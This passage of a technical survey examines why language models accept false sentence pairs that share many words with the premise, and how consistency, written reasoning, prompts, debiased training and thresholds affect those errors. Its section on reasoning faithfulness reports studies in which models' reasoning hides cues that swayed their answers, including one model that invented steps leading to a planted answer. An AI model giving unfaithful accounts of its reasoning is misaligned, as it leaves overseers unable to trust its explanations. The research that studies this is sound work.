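Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, turned this kind of check into a measure. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that a model gets right, its consistency is the average over all problems of:

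θ² + (1 − θ)²

A model's consistency is the probability that it answers two paraphrases of the same problem either both correctly or both incorrectly. Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it answers every wording of 80% of the problems correctly and every wording of the other 20% incorrectly, its consistency is 1, and wording plays no part in its errors. If it instead answers 80% of the wordings of each problem correctly, its consistency is 0.68, and all its errors depend on wording.

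A fine-tuned RoBERTa model was 84.6% accurate and 90.1% consistent on one of the paper's datasets, which asks whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. By the paper's formulas, wording accounts for about 38% of the variance in whether the model's answers were right. The paraphrases changed several aspects of the wording at once, so to study overlap a tester would also have to record how many words each version shares with the premise. High consistency alone does not show understanding. On another dataset, a simple word-counting model was perfectly consistent but only 52.4% accurate.

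The last row of the table swaps the manager and the professor, so the premise has the same words but the right answer becomes yes. A model that accepts the hypothesis under both premises either isn't using the difference between them or infers too much in the original case. The hypothesis about the bankers distinguishes these two explanations, since only a word-matching model should accept it.

**Using invented nouns.** The pair becomes "The plint near the dorvan recommended the skeebs" and "The dorvan recommended the skeebs". The model can't have learned whether dorvans recommend skeebs or memorised the pair. If the error disappears, something about the original nouns contributed to it. If it remains, any of the four causes in the table could still explain it, because all of them depend on the form of the sentence. Invented words may make the task harder.

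One set of answers is weak evidence, because models also make erratic mistakes. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven instruction-tuned models whether a word belonged to a short list. Llama-3.3-70B correctly said that "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" doesn't contain "East", but got it wrong when the list was reordered to "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". A tester therefore needs dozens of sets like the one above, with different nouns and verbs, and should ask each question in a new conversation. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns, so a model guessing at random would produce any given pattern about 3% of the time.

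The list questions need almost no reasoning, yet five of the seven models wrongly answered yes more often when the missing word was related to the list, such as "Diamonds" in the example, than when it came from another list. The difficulty of the questions can't easily explain that difference.

Some results don't show whether overlap reliance or weak reasoning caused the errors. A model that says yes to everything may instead have a yes-bias. The two causes can also occur together, if a model analyses easy sentences properly but falls back on matching words when the grammar is too hard. Either removing the shared words or simplifying the sentence would then eliminate the error.

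### Error types in written explanations

To look for causes, Yuan and colleagues asked each model for a step-by-step analysis before its answer and sorted the errors they found in these analyses into three types.

Distraction errors occur when irrelevant text causes the model to miss the relevant content. For example, one premise repeated "red is red" several times before "Look, there's a legend here." The model described the premise as a series of repetitions and found no connection with the hypothesis, "See, there is a well known hero here."

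In disguised comprehension, the model replaces the text's meaning with a similar one. For example, a model restated "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as "some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers", then accepted that the managers introduced the bankers.

A logical fallacy is an error in which the model oversimplifies an inference. For example, given "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", a model concluded that the judge knew the lawyer.

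These types don't correspond to the two causes. The distraction example involves no overlap reliance, since the model wrongly rejected a connection. In the example about the doctors, the model misread the premise and then went from "it is possible" to "true", which looks like a reasoning error, but the hypothesis is also an unbroken run of the premise's words, and this overlap may have prompted both steps. The same is true of the example about the judge and the lawyer. Gemini-Pro called the two sentences about the bankers "syntactically identical", which is the closest any of the explanations comes to describing a match. Yuan and colleagues give one example of each type and don't report how common each type was.

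They also scored the explanations automatically. For the internal consistency score, an NLI model compares every pair of steps in an explanation, counting the final answer as a step. An explanation scores 0 if the model puts the probability of a contradiction above one third for any pair, and 1 otherwise. Most models averaged below 50%, so according to the paper, more than half of their explanations contradict themselves.

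The next table compares this score with accuracy on the false HANS pairs, using the same prompt.

| Model | Measure | Shared words only | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accuracy | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4 | Consistency | 11.3% | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | Accuracy | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | Consistency | 6.9% | 24.0% | 34.0% |
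| Mistral-7B | Accuracy | 94.7% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Consistency | 29.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% |

All three models had their lowest consistency on the pairs they judged most accurately. GPT-4 got all of those pairs right, but nearly nine in ten of its explanations counted as contradictory. This is likely because a good explanation of why "The actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow has to state both what happened and what the hypothesis claims, and the NLI model may treat these two statements as a contradiction in the reasoning.

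The scoring rule is also strict, because a single flagged pair of steps fails the whole explanation. An explanation with five steps has ten pairs, so if the NLI model wrongly flagged 10% of pairs independently, only 35% of sound five-step explanations would pass. NLI models are also prone to the shortcuts under study. The published figures appear to contain at least one mistake too, because Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo have identical consistency scores in all four groups of pairs for the stricter forms of the overlap rule.

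Another measure, semantic fidelity, is the similarity between BERT's vectors for the prompt and the model's output. Nearly all scores were above 85%. But Denning and colleagues found that BERT's vectors reflect sentence structure more than who did what, so an explanation could swap the manager and the professor and still score well.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Their stated confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often far above their accuracy, especially on the pairs designed to mislead. This overconfidence doesn't identify the cause of the errors either, because a model can be equally confident in a word match and in a faulty inference. The larger gap between confidence and accuracy on the misleading pairs may only reflect lower accuracy. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a gap of 10 points when it is 80% accurate and 40 points when it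 is 50% accurate.

### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. When the model switches to the cued answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that its cues switched about 10–30% of reasoning models' answers, compared with 1–5% from random variation and prompt sensitivity.

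Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7% to 89.9% of switched answers. These figures depend heavily on the grader. For all models combined, one automatic method found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and another in 82.6%. A rougher keyword count found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer may miss most acknowledgements.

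Word overlap is a less obvious cue than a professor's opinion, because no sentence in the prompt points to an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared direct descriptions of a user's preferences with raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. When the cue was implicit, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer. If this also holds when models compare pairs of texts, they would seldom write that they answered yes because the words matched.

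*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which a model invented arithmetic steps that led to a planted answer. An explanation of a pair judgement could likewise present a word match as a grammatical analysis, and a reader would then mistake reliance on overlap for a reasoning error.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cue and still be faithful, because any short account of a model's computation is incomplete. They tested three small models and found that when a model switched its answer after seeing a cue, its reasoning didn't mention the cue at least 80% of the time. But when they sampled the reasoning 16 times, one model's chance of mentioning the professor cue at least once rose to nearly 90%. They also found that reasoning that never mentions a cue can still carry part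 of its effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that a hint biases the reasoning subtly and the bias builds up over many sentences.

The objection is weaker for cues like overlap. When Zaman and Srivastava used black squares to mark the right answers in the prompt's solved examples and a wrong answer in the new question, the models almost never mentioned the squares. Extra samples made little difference. Of these tests, this one is most like a few-shot prompt in which overlap happens to match the labels, although a black square is a visible mark and overlap is a relation between two texts. None of these studies used overlap as the cue. A tester could add shared words to false pairs, select the answers that change from no to yes, and count how many explanations mention the matching words.

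Another approach is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The two sets used different kinds of error, but the rate was still higher, at 64.5%, on a hard arithmetic task that used numerical errors, as the school mathematics did. On easy problems, the written steps may have little influence on the answer.

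For the pair about the bankers, a tester could change "the professor recommended the bankers" in the model's analysis to "the manager recommended the bankers". If the model still answered yes, that step did not determine its answer. If the model switched to no, the step mattered, but the test wouldn't show whether the step came from a misreading or a word match.

Automatic grading adds uncertainty. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify whether the tested model had silently ignored an inserted error or openly corrected it. The share of silent cases among the answers that avoided the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the grader's instructions. Two people independently labelled 500 cases and agreed on 97.4%, so human readers are a better choice for grading a sample of explanations.

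### Human errors and disputed labels

People misread such sentences too. In an experiment described in *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing*, many participants named the dog as the actor in "The dog was bitten by the man." The first noun usually names the actor, and dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs. In *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension*, passive sentences were the second fastest to read of the four types tested, but people understood them least accurately.

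Matching words can also sway people, as earlier research on relevance judgements found, but a misleading run of words doesn't always determine how they judge a sentence. For example, "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team" contains the run "the player tossed a frisbee", although the opposing team tossed it to the player. In *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?*, Paape, Vasishth and Engbert (2021) tracked people's eyes as they read German sentences with similar misleading runs. The runs disrupted reading immediately, but there was no sign that they led people to accept ungrammatical sentences.

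Psychologists also have trouble separating a specific misreading from general difficulty. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of the theory that people analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires, and found mixed evidence. One study used Czech sentences that at first seem to say that boys chased a dog and a cat, but the cat turns out to belong to the next clause. Readers made more mistakes about what the boys chased, but also about misreadings that the sentences never suggest. The study concluded that the sentences were simply hard. "The bankers recommended the professor" is a similar control for models, at least for errors caused by an unbroken run of words.

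People label most of the data, and they can make mistakes. Young cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the labels in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, are wrong, though the rate for pairs of texts may differ. Such mistakes matter most for strong models. Suppose 1,000 pairs are labeled "false" but 30 are really true, and a model accepts 29 of those 30. If it also accepts 2% of the other 970, it has about 48 apparent false positives, 60% of which are correct answers. If it accepts half of the other 970, only about 6% of its apparent false positives are correct.

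Other labels are open to dispute. A judge who knew that the lawyer thanked the actor didn't necessarily know the lawyer, so a strict reader will say that "The judge knew the lawyer" doesn't follow. A reader who takes "follows" to mean "is probably true" might accept it, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a reasoning error, because it is applying a different standard.

Before attributing errors to the model, a tester should have at least two people judge the disputed pairs under a written definition of the relation, without seeing the existing label or the model's answer. They should also judge some pairs the model apparently got right, because rechecking only its apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.

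## What reduces overlap reliance, and at what cost

A remedy for overlap reliance should make a model reject more high-overlap negatives and still accept true pairs. A rise in precision doesn't prove this, because a model that merely answers "no" more often may also become more precise. It is more useful to compare the drop in false positives with the drop in recall.

### Examples that break the tie

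The four-example prompt shown earlier fits the overlap rule as well as the intended one. A user can repair it by including true pairs with little overlap and false pairs with a lot. The repaired prompt begins with an instruction:

> Decide whether text B must be true if text A is true. Answer yes or no.

Six examples follow, in mixed order, and then the new pair.

| Text A | Text B | Overlap | Answer |
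|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot and went home. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 5/5 | Yes |
| The guard was followed by the driver. | The guard followed the driver. | 5/5 | No |
| Two boys are playing football in the park. | Some children are outdoors. | 1/4 | Yes |
| If the rain stops, the match will begin. | The match will begin. | 4/4 | No |
| The shop closes at six. | Dogs need exercise. | 0/3 | No |
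| The baker was greeted by the tailor. | The tailor greeted the baker. | 5/5 | Yes |

Half of the high-overlap pairs and half of the low-overlap pairs are true, so overlap no longer predicts the answer. The two passive sentences have opposite answers so that the model can't learn to reject every passive, as BERT did.

Si and colleagues tested this kind of repair on the GPT-3 models by replacing eight of the 16 examples in their ambiguous prompts with tie-breaking ones. Separately, they tried adding an instruction, adding a fixed explanation after each example, and using meaningful label words ("yes" and "no" after "Entailed?") instead of 1 and 0. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of answers that followed the intended rule. The averages cover NLI, question answering and toxicity.

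| Change to the prompt | Base model, average | Instruction-tuned model, average | Base model, NLI with overlap | Instruction-tuned model, NLI with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | +7.4 | +10.1 |
| Tie-breaking examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +24.4 | +12.3 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | −1.1 | +3.8 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.0 | +5.6 |

On average, instructions helped the instruction-tuned model most and the base model least. But when overlap was the competing rule in NLI, tie-breaking examples worked best for both. They brought the base model to 54.9%, close to no preference, and the instruction-tuned model to 73.1%. Half the test pairs were high-overlap negatives and half were low-overlap positives, so a model that only answered yes less often would do better on the negatives and worse on the positives. The results combine the two halves, so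 they don't give precision or recall.

Warning a model about shared words may help less than expected. Si and colleagues also instructed the models to answer according to overlap itself. The instruction-tuned model then followed the overlap rule 35.4% of the time, down slightly from 39.2% with no instruction. A model can apparently be influenced by overlap and still be bad at checking for it when asked. They didn't test an instruction to ignore overlap.

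New examples can also overcorrect, as Shrestha's advice about product codes did, so a user should test the revised prompt on ordinary pairs as well as on the errors it was meant to fix.

### Training against the shortcut

People who can retrain a model have more options. One is product of experts, which during training combines the model's predictions with those of a second model that relies on the shortcut. Learning what the shortcut already predicts then does little to reduce the main model's training loss. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several such methods on BERT, averaging three training runs for each.

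With ordinary training, BERT rejected 9.5% of the false HANS pairs that only shared words. With the best variant of product of experts, it rejected 55.5%, although this figure varied widely between training runs. It improved less on the stricter forms of overlap, from 1.4% to 19.3% when the shared words formed an unbroken sequence and from 5.3% to 34.7% when they formed a grammatical unit. Across HANS, precision rose from about 0.51 to 0.60. The paper reports recall above 97%, though its overall accuracy figures imply about 93%.

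Another method, LEACE, edits the model's internal vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a chosen feature in them. With LEACE, BERT rejected 40% of all false pairs, more than with product of experts, but it accepted only 72% of the true ones, and its precision was about 0.55. A comparison based only on false pairs would have ranked LEACE first.

Studies of newer models have similar findings but give less detail. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that adding natural-language information about the task to the training signal improved the HANS accuracy of LLaMA and Qwen models, mostly on false pairs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified attention heads that help process grammar in Gemma 3 1B, without changing the model's weights. The model's accuracy on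 HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, still close to chance.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably reduce overlap reliance either. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on nine record-matching datasets. When the test pairs differed from the training pairs in certain ways, larger models could rely more on shortcuts, which lowered their precision. The researchers conclude that representative training data can matter as much as model size.

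### Written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their results are more mixed for false pairs that only share words. The table compares prompts containing three solved examples, with and without reasoning written by GPT-4.

| Model | Recall, without → with reasoning | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.78 |
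| GPT-4 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.07 → 0.36 | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.96 → 0.34 | 0.51 → 0.70 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.15 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

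Precision rose for four models and fell for the other four. LLaMA2-Chat-70B, which had accepted nearly every pair before, improved most. Its accuracy on false pairs rose from 3.6% to 66.2%, though its accuracy on true pairs fell from 100% to 78.2%. Gemini-Pro became worse at both accepting true pairs and rejecting false ones.

With no examples in the prompt, written reasoning raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's precision from 0.63 to 0.70 but lowered its recall from 0.99 to 0.60. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of pair fell from 71% to 67%, so the rise in precision is misleading. The model said yes less often but did not get better at telling true pairs from false ones.

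The effect of reasoning also depends on the form of the shortcut. When GPT-4 was given no examples, reasoning reduced the share of false pairs it accepted from 20% to 6% if the hypothesis was a grammatical unit of the premise, but increased it from 27% to 39% if the hypothesis was only an unbroken run of words from the premise.

Models trained to reason can be very good at inference. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash was 99.6% accurate on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B had 99.2% precision but 42.8% recall, because it rejected most of the valid arguments. The test didn't vary word overlap.

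In relevance labelling, reasoning can produce more yes answers. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, asked GPT-5.1 to rate passages from 0 to 3. Its average rating was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, compared with 0.79 from human assessors. But the researchers examined 94 apparent false positives and judged 89 of them to be mistakes in the human labels. For a query asking what axon terminals are, for example, the assessor had given a 0 to a passage about the small bulges at the end of an axon. Although the researchers rechecked only disputed yes answers, the result suggests that measured precision can understate a strong model's performance.

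### Moving the threshold

Some models provide a probability for each answer, so a user can set the threshold for accepting a yes above 50%. This can correct a bias toward yes, but it can't separate pairs that the model scores alike.

Two invented models illustrate the difference. Each judges 100 true and 100 false pairs, and 90 pairs in each set have high overlap. A model answers yes if a pair's score is above the threshold. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives each group's average score and the share of yes answers at two thresholds.

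| | Yes-biased model: average | Yes, threshold 0 | Yes, threshold 2.5 | Overlap-reliant model: average | Yes, threshold 0 | Yes, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, high overlap | 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| True, low overlap | 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| False, high overlap | 1 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| False, low overlap | 1 | 0.84 | 0.07 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
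| **Recall** | | 1.00 | 0.93 | | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| **Precision** | | 0.54 | 0.93 | | 0.52 | 0.69 |

At a threshold of 0, both models have high recall and low precision. The yes-biased model already scores true pairs well above false ones, so a better threshold solves most of the problem. The overlap-reliant model scores false high-overlap pairs above true low-overlap ones, so a stricter threshold rejects nearly all the true low-overlap pairs while still accepting almost a third of the false high-overlap ones.

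A separate threshold for each level of overlap would recover some of the lost pairs. With thresholds of 2 for high overlap and −1 for low overlap, recall rises to 0.69 and precision stays at 0.69. But no threshold can change the scores themselves, and the average scores of true and false high-overlap pairs are still only 1 apart.

Calibrating the label probabilities also doesn't change how the model ranks pairs. A common method is to give the model an empty input in the same prompt, measure the probability it gives each label, and use those probabilities to correct its output on real inputs. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for an empty pair, the odds are 4 to 1. A real pair at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so its corrected odds are 9/4, or a probability of about 69%. The correction divides every pair's odds by the same number, so their order stays the same. Si and colleagues calibrated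 the labels in their tests, and the base model still favored overlap.

Stricter thresholds can also lower recall substantially. *EVADE* (2025) describes models that checked whether explanations for NLI labels were valid. Recall fell steadily as the required score rose, most sharply from about 0.7 upward. For smaller models, very high thresholds lowered precision too.

Written reasoning can make thresholds less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that detect unsafe text or check whether a passage supports an answer. Reasoning usually raised accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged as unsafe, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed the classifier's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when its answers were wrong. As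 another model reasoned about one safe text, the probability it gave that the text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%.

Averaging the scores with and without reasoning helped. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B found 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results are evidence about thresholds rather than overlap, because a positive in this task is an unsupported answer, and a model that trusted matching words would miss positives instead of reporting too many.

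Asking a model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for its probabilities when those aren't available. For QwQ-32B on safety tests, at the same 1% limit, thresholds on stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for thresholds on the model's probabilities.

### Errors that resist correction

A better prompt may leave most errors in place. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models texts to label as toxic or not, first with only the name of the task and then with definitions, solved examples or both. The revised prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, but only 20.8% of those in which the model had stated more than 90% confidence.

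Prompts also made some correct answers wrong. Adding the dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there are just two labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definition corrected about 65 labels per 1,000 texts and introduced about 48 errors.

Repeated correction did little better. Casanova and colleagues tried three turns of correction, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. By the third turn, this had corrected 18.7% of errors and 8.5% of high-confidence errors.

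These rates don't carry over directly to pairs of texts. People disagree about what counts as toxic, and a model may have learned a different definition from the one in the prompt. Relevance labelling has a similar problem, but "The actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow from the passive sentence under any ordinary definition of "follow". The study also used single texts, so it didn't measure overlap. It found somewhat more correction, 45.0% with examples, on tests of irony and subjectivity.

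The method does carry over. A tester should count both the errors a new prompt fixes and the correct answers it breaks, separately for true and false pairs. A prompt that only makes the model more cautious will correct false positives but also turn true positives into false negatives.

### Checking the yes answers

A user who needs high recall can accept an imprecise first pass and apply a stricter test to its yes answers. Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first pass, and R₂ and F₂ those of the second test on the pairs it receives. The combined recall is R₁ × R₂ and the combined false-positive rate is F₁ × F₂. If the tests cost c₁ and c₂ per pair and π is the base rate, then:

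cost per true case found = [c₁ + c₂(πR₁ + (1 − π)F₁)] ÷ (πR₁R₂)

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs from a keyword search, the overlap rule accepted 95 of the 100 true pairs and 540 of the 900 false ones. Suppose this first pass costs 1 unit per pair, and a stricter second test costs 10 and accepts 90% of the true pairs and 10% of the false pairs it receives. The table also shows the stricter test used alone, assuming it accepts 90% of all true pairs and 2% of the false pairs that the first pass would have rejected. In the last row, a person also checks every final yes answer, at 20 units each.

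| | First pass only | First pass, then stricter test | Stricter test on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs found | 95 | 85.5 | 90 |
| False pairs accepted | 540 | 54 | 61 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Cost of the tests | 1,000 | 7,350 | 10,000 |
| Cost per true pair | 11 | 86 | 111 |
| Cost per true pair, with human check | 144 | 119 | 145 |

The first pass alone is cheapest only if we leave out the work of reading its 540 false positives. Adding the second test reduces that work but loses almost ten true pairs. This saves only a modest amount over running the second test on every pair, because the first pass sends on 635 of the 1,000 pairs. If the false pairs were random, it would send on only 140, and the cost per true pair before human checking would fall from 86 to 28.

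This depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. If it also relied on overlap and accepted 95% of the true pairs and 90% of the false pairs it received, precision would rise only from 0.15 to 0.16, at more than seven times the cost of the first pass alone. A tester should therefore measure F₂ on false pairs that the first pass accepted, not on random false pairs.

One way to make the second test different is to ask how the texts differ. In *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model*, Bopardikar, Wang and Zou (2025) had a model list the matching and non-matching words in two records, name the most important attributes, and only then decide. They also tried having the model argue for and against a match before choosing between the arguments. In their example, both products are made by Panasonic, but one is a camera and the other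 a phone. They used these prompts to make the main judgement, not as a second check, and found improvements in several cases but not all.

A strict verification step can reject too many correct passages. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) describes a system, entered in a 2026 competition on legal entailment, that ranked candidate passages in two stages and then used language models to verify them. Its most precise version had the highest precision of any team, 0.76, compared with 0.45 for the winning system, but it found only about 25% of the correct passages. The paper attributes this to overly strict models and suggests looser prompts or a larger pool of candidates. A larger pool would help only with correct passages that the system dropped before verification.

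Users can also save money by reserving slow reasoning for difficult pairs. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) recommends this for models that grade other models' answers. On its reasoning questions, 16.6% of the judgements were right only with reasoning and 1.7% only without it, while on ordinary chat both modes were right 93.4% of the time. For pairs of texts, it is hard to decide which ones need reasoning. Models are often overconfident on high-overlap pairs, so a system that rechecks only low-confidence answers would miss many errors. Using reasoning to recheck every yes answer on a high-overlap pair would catch them but cost more.
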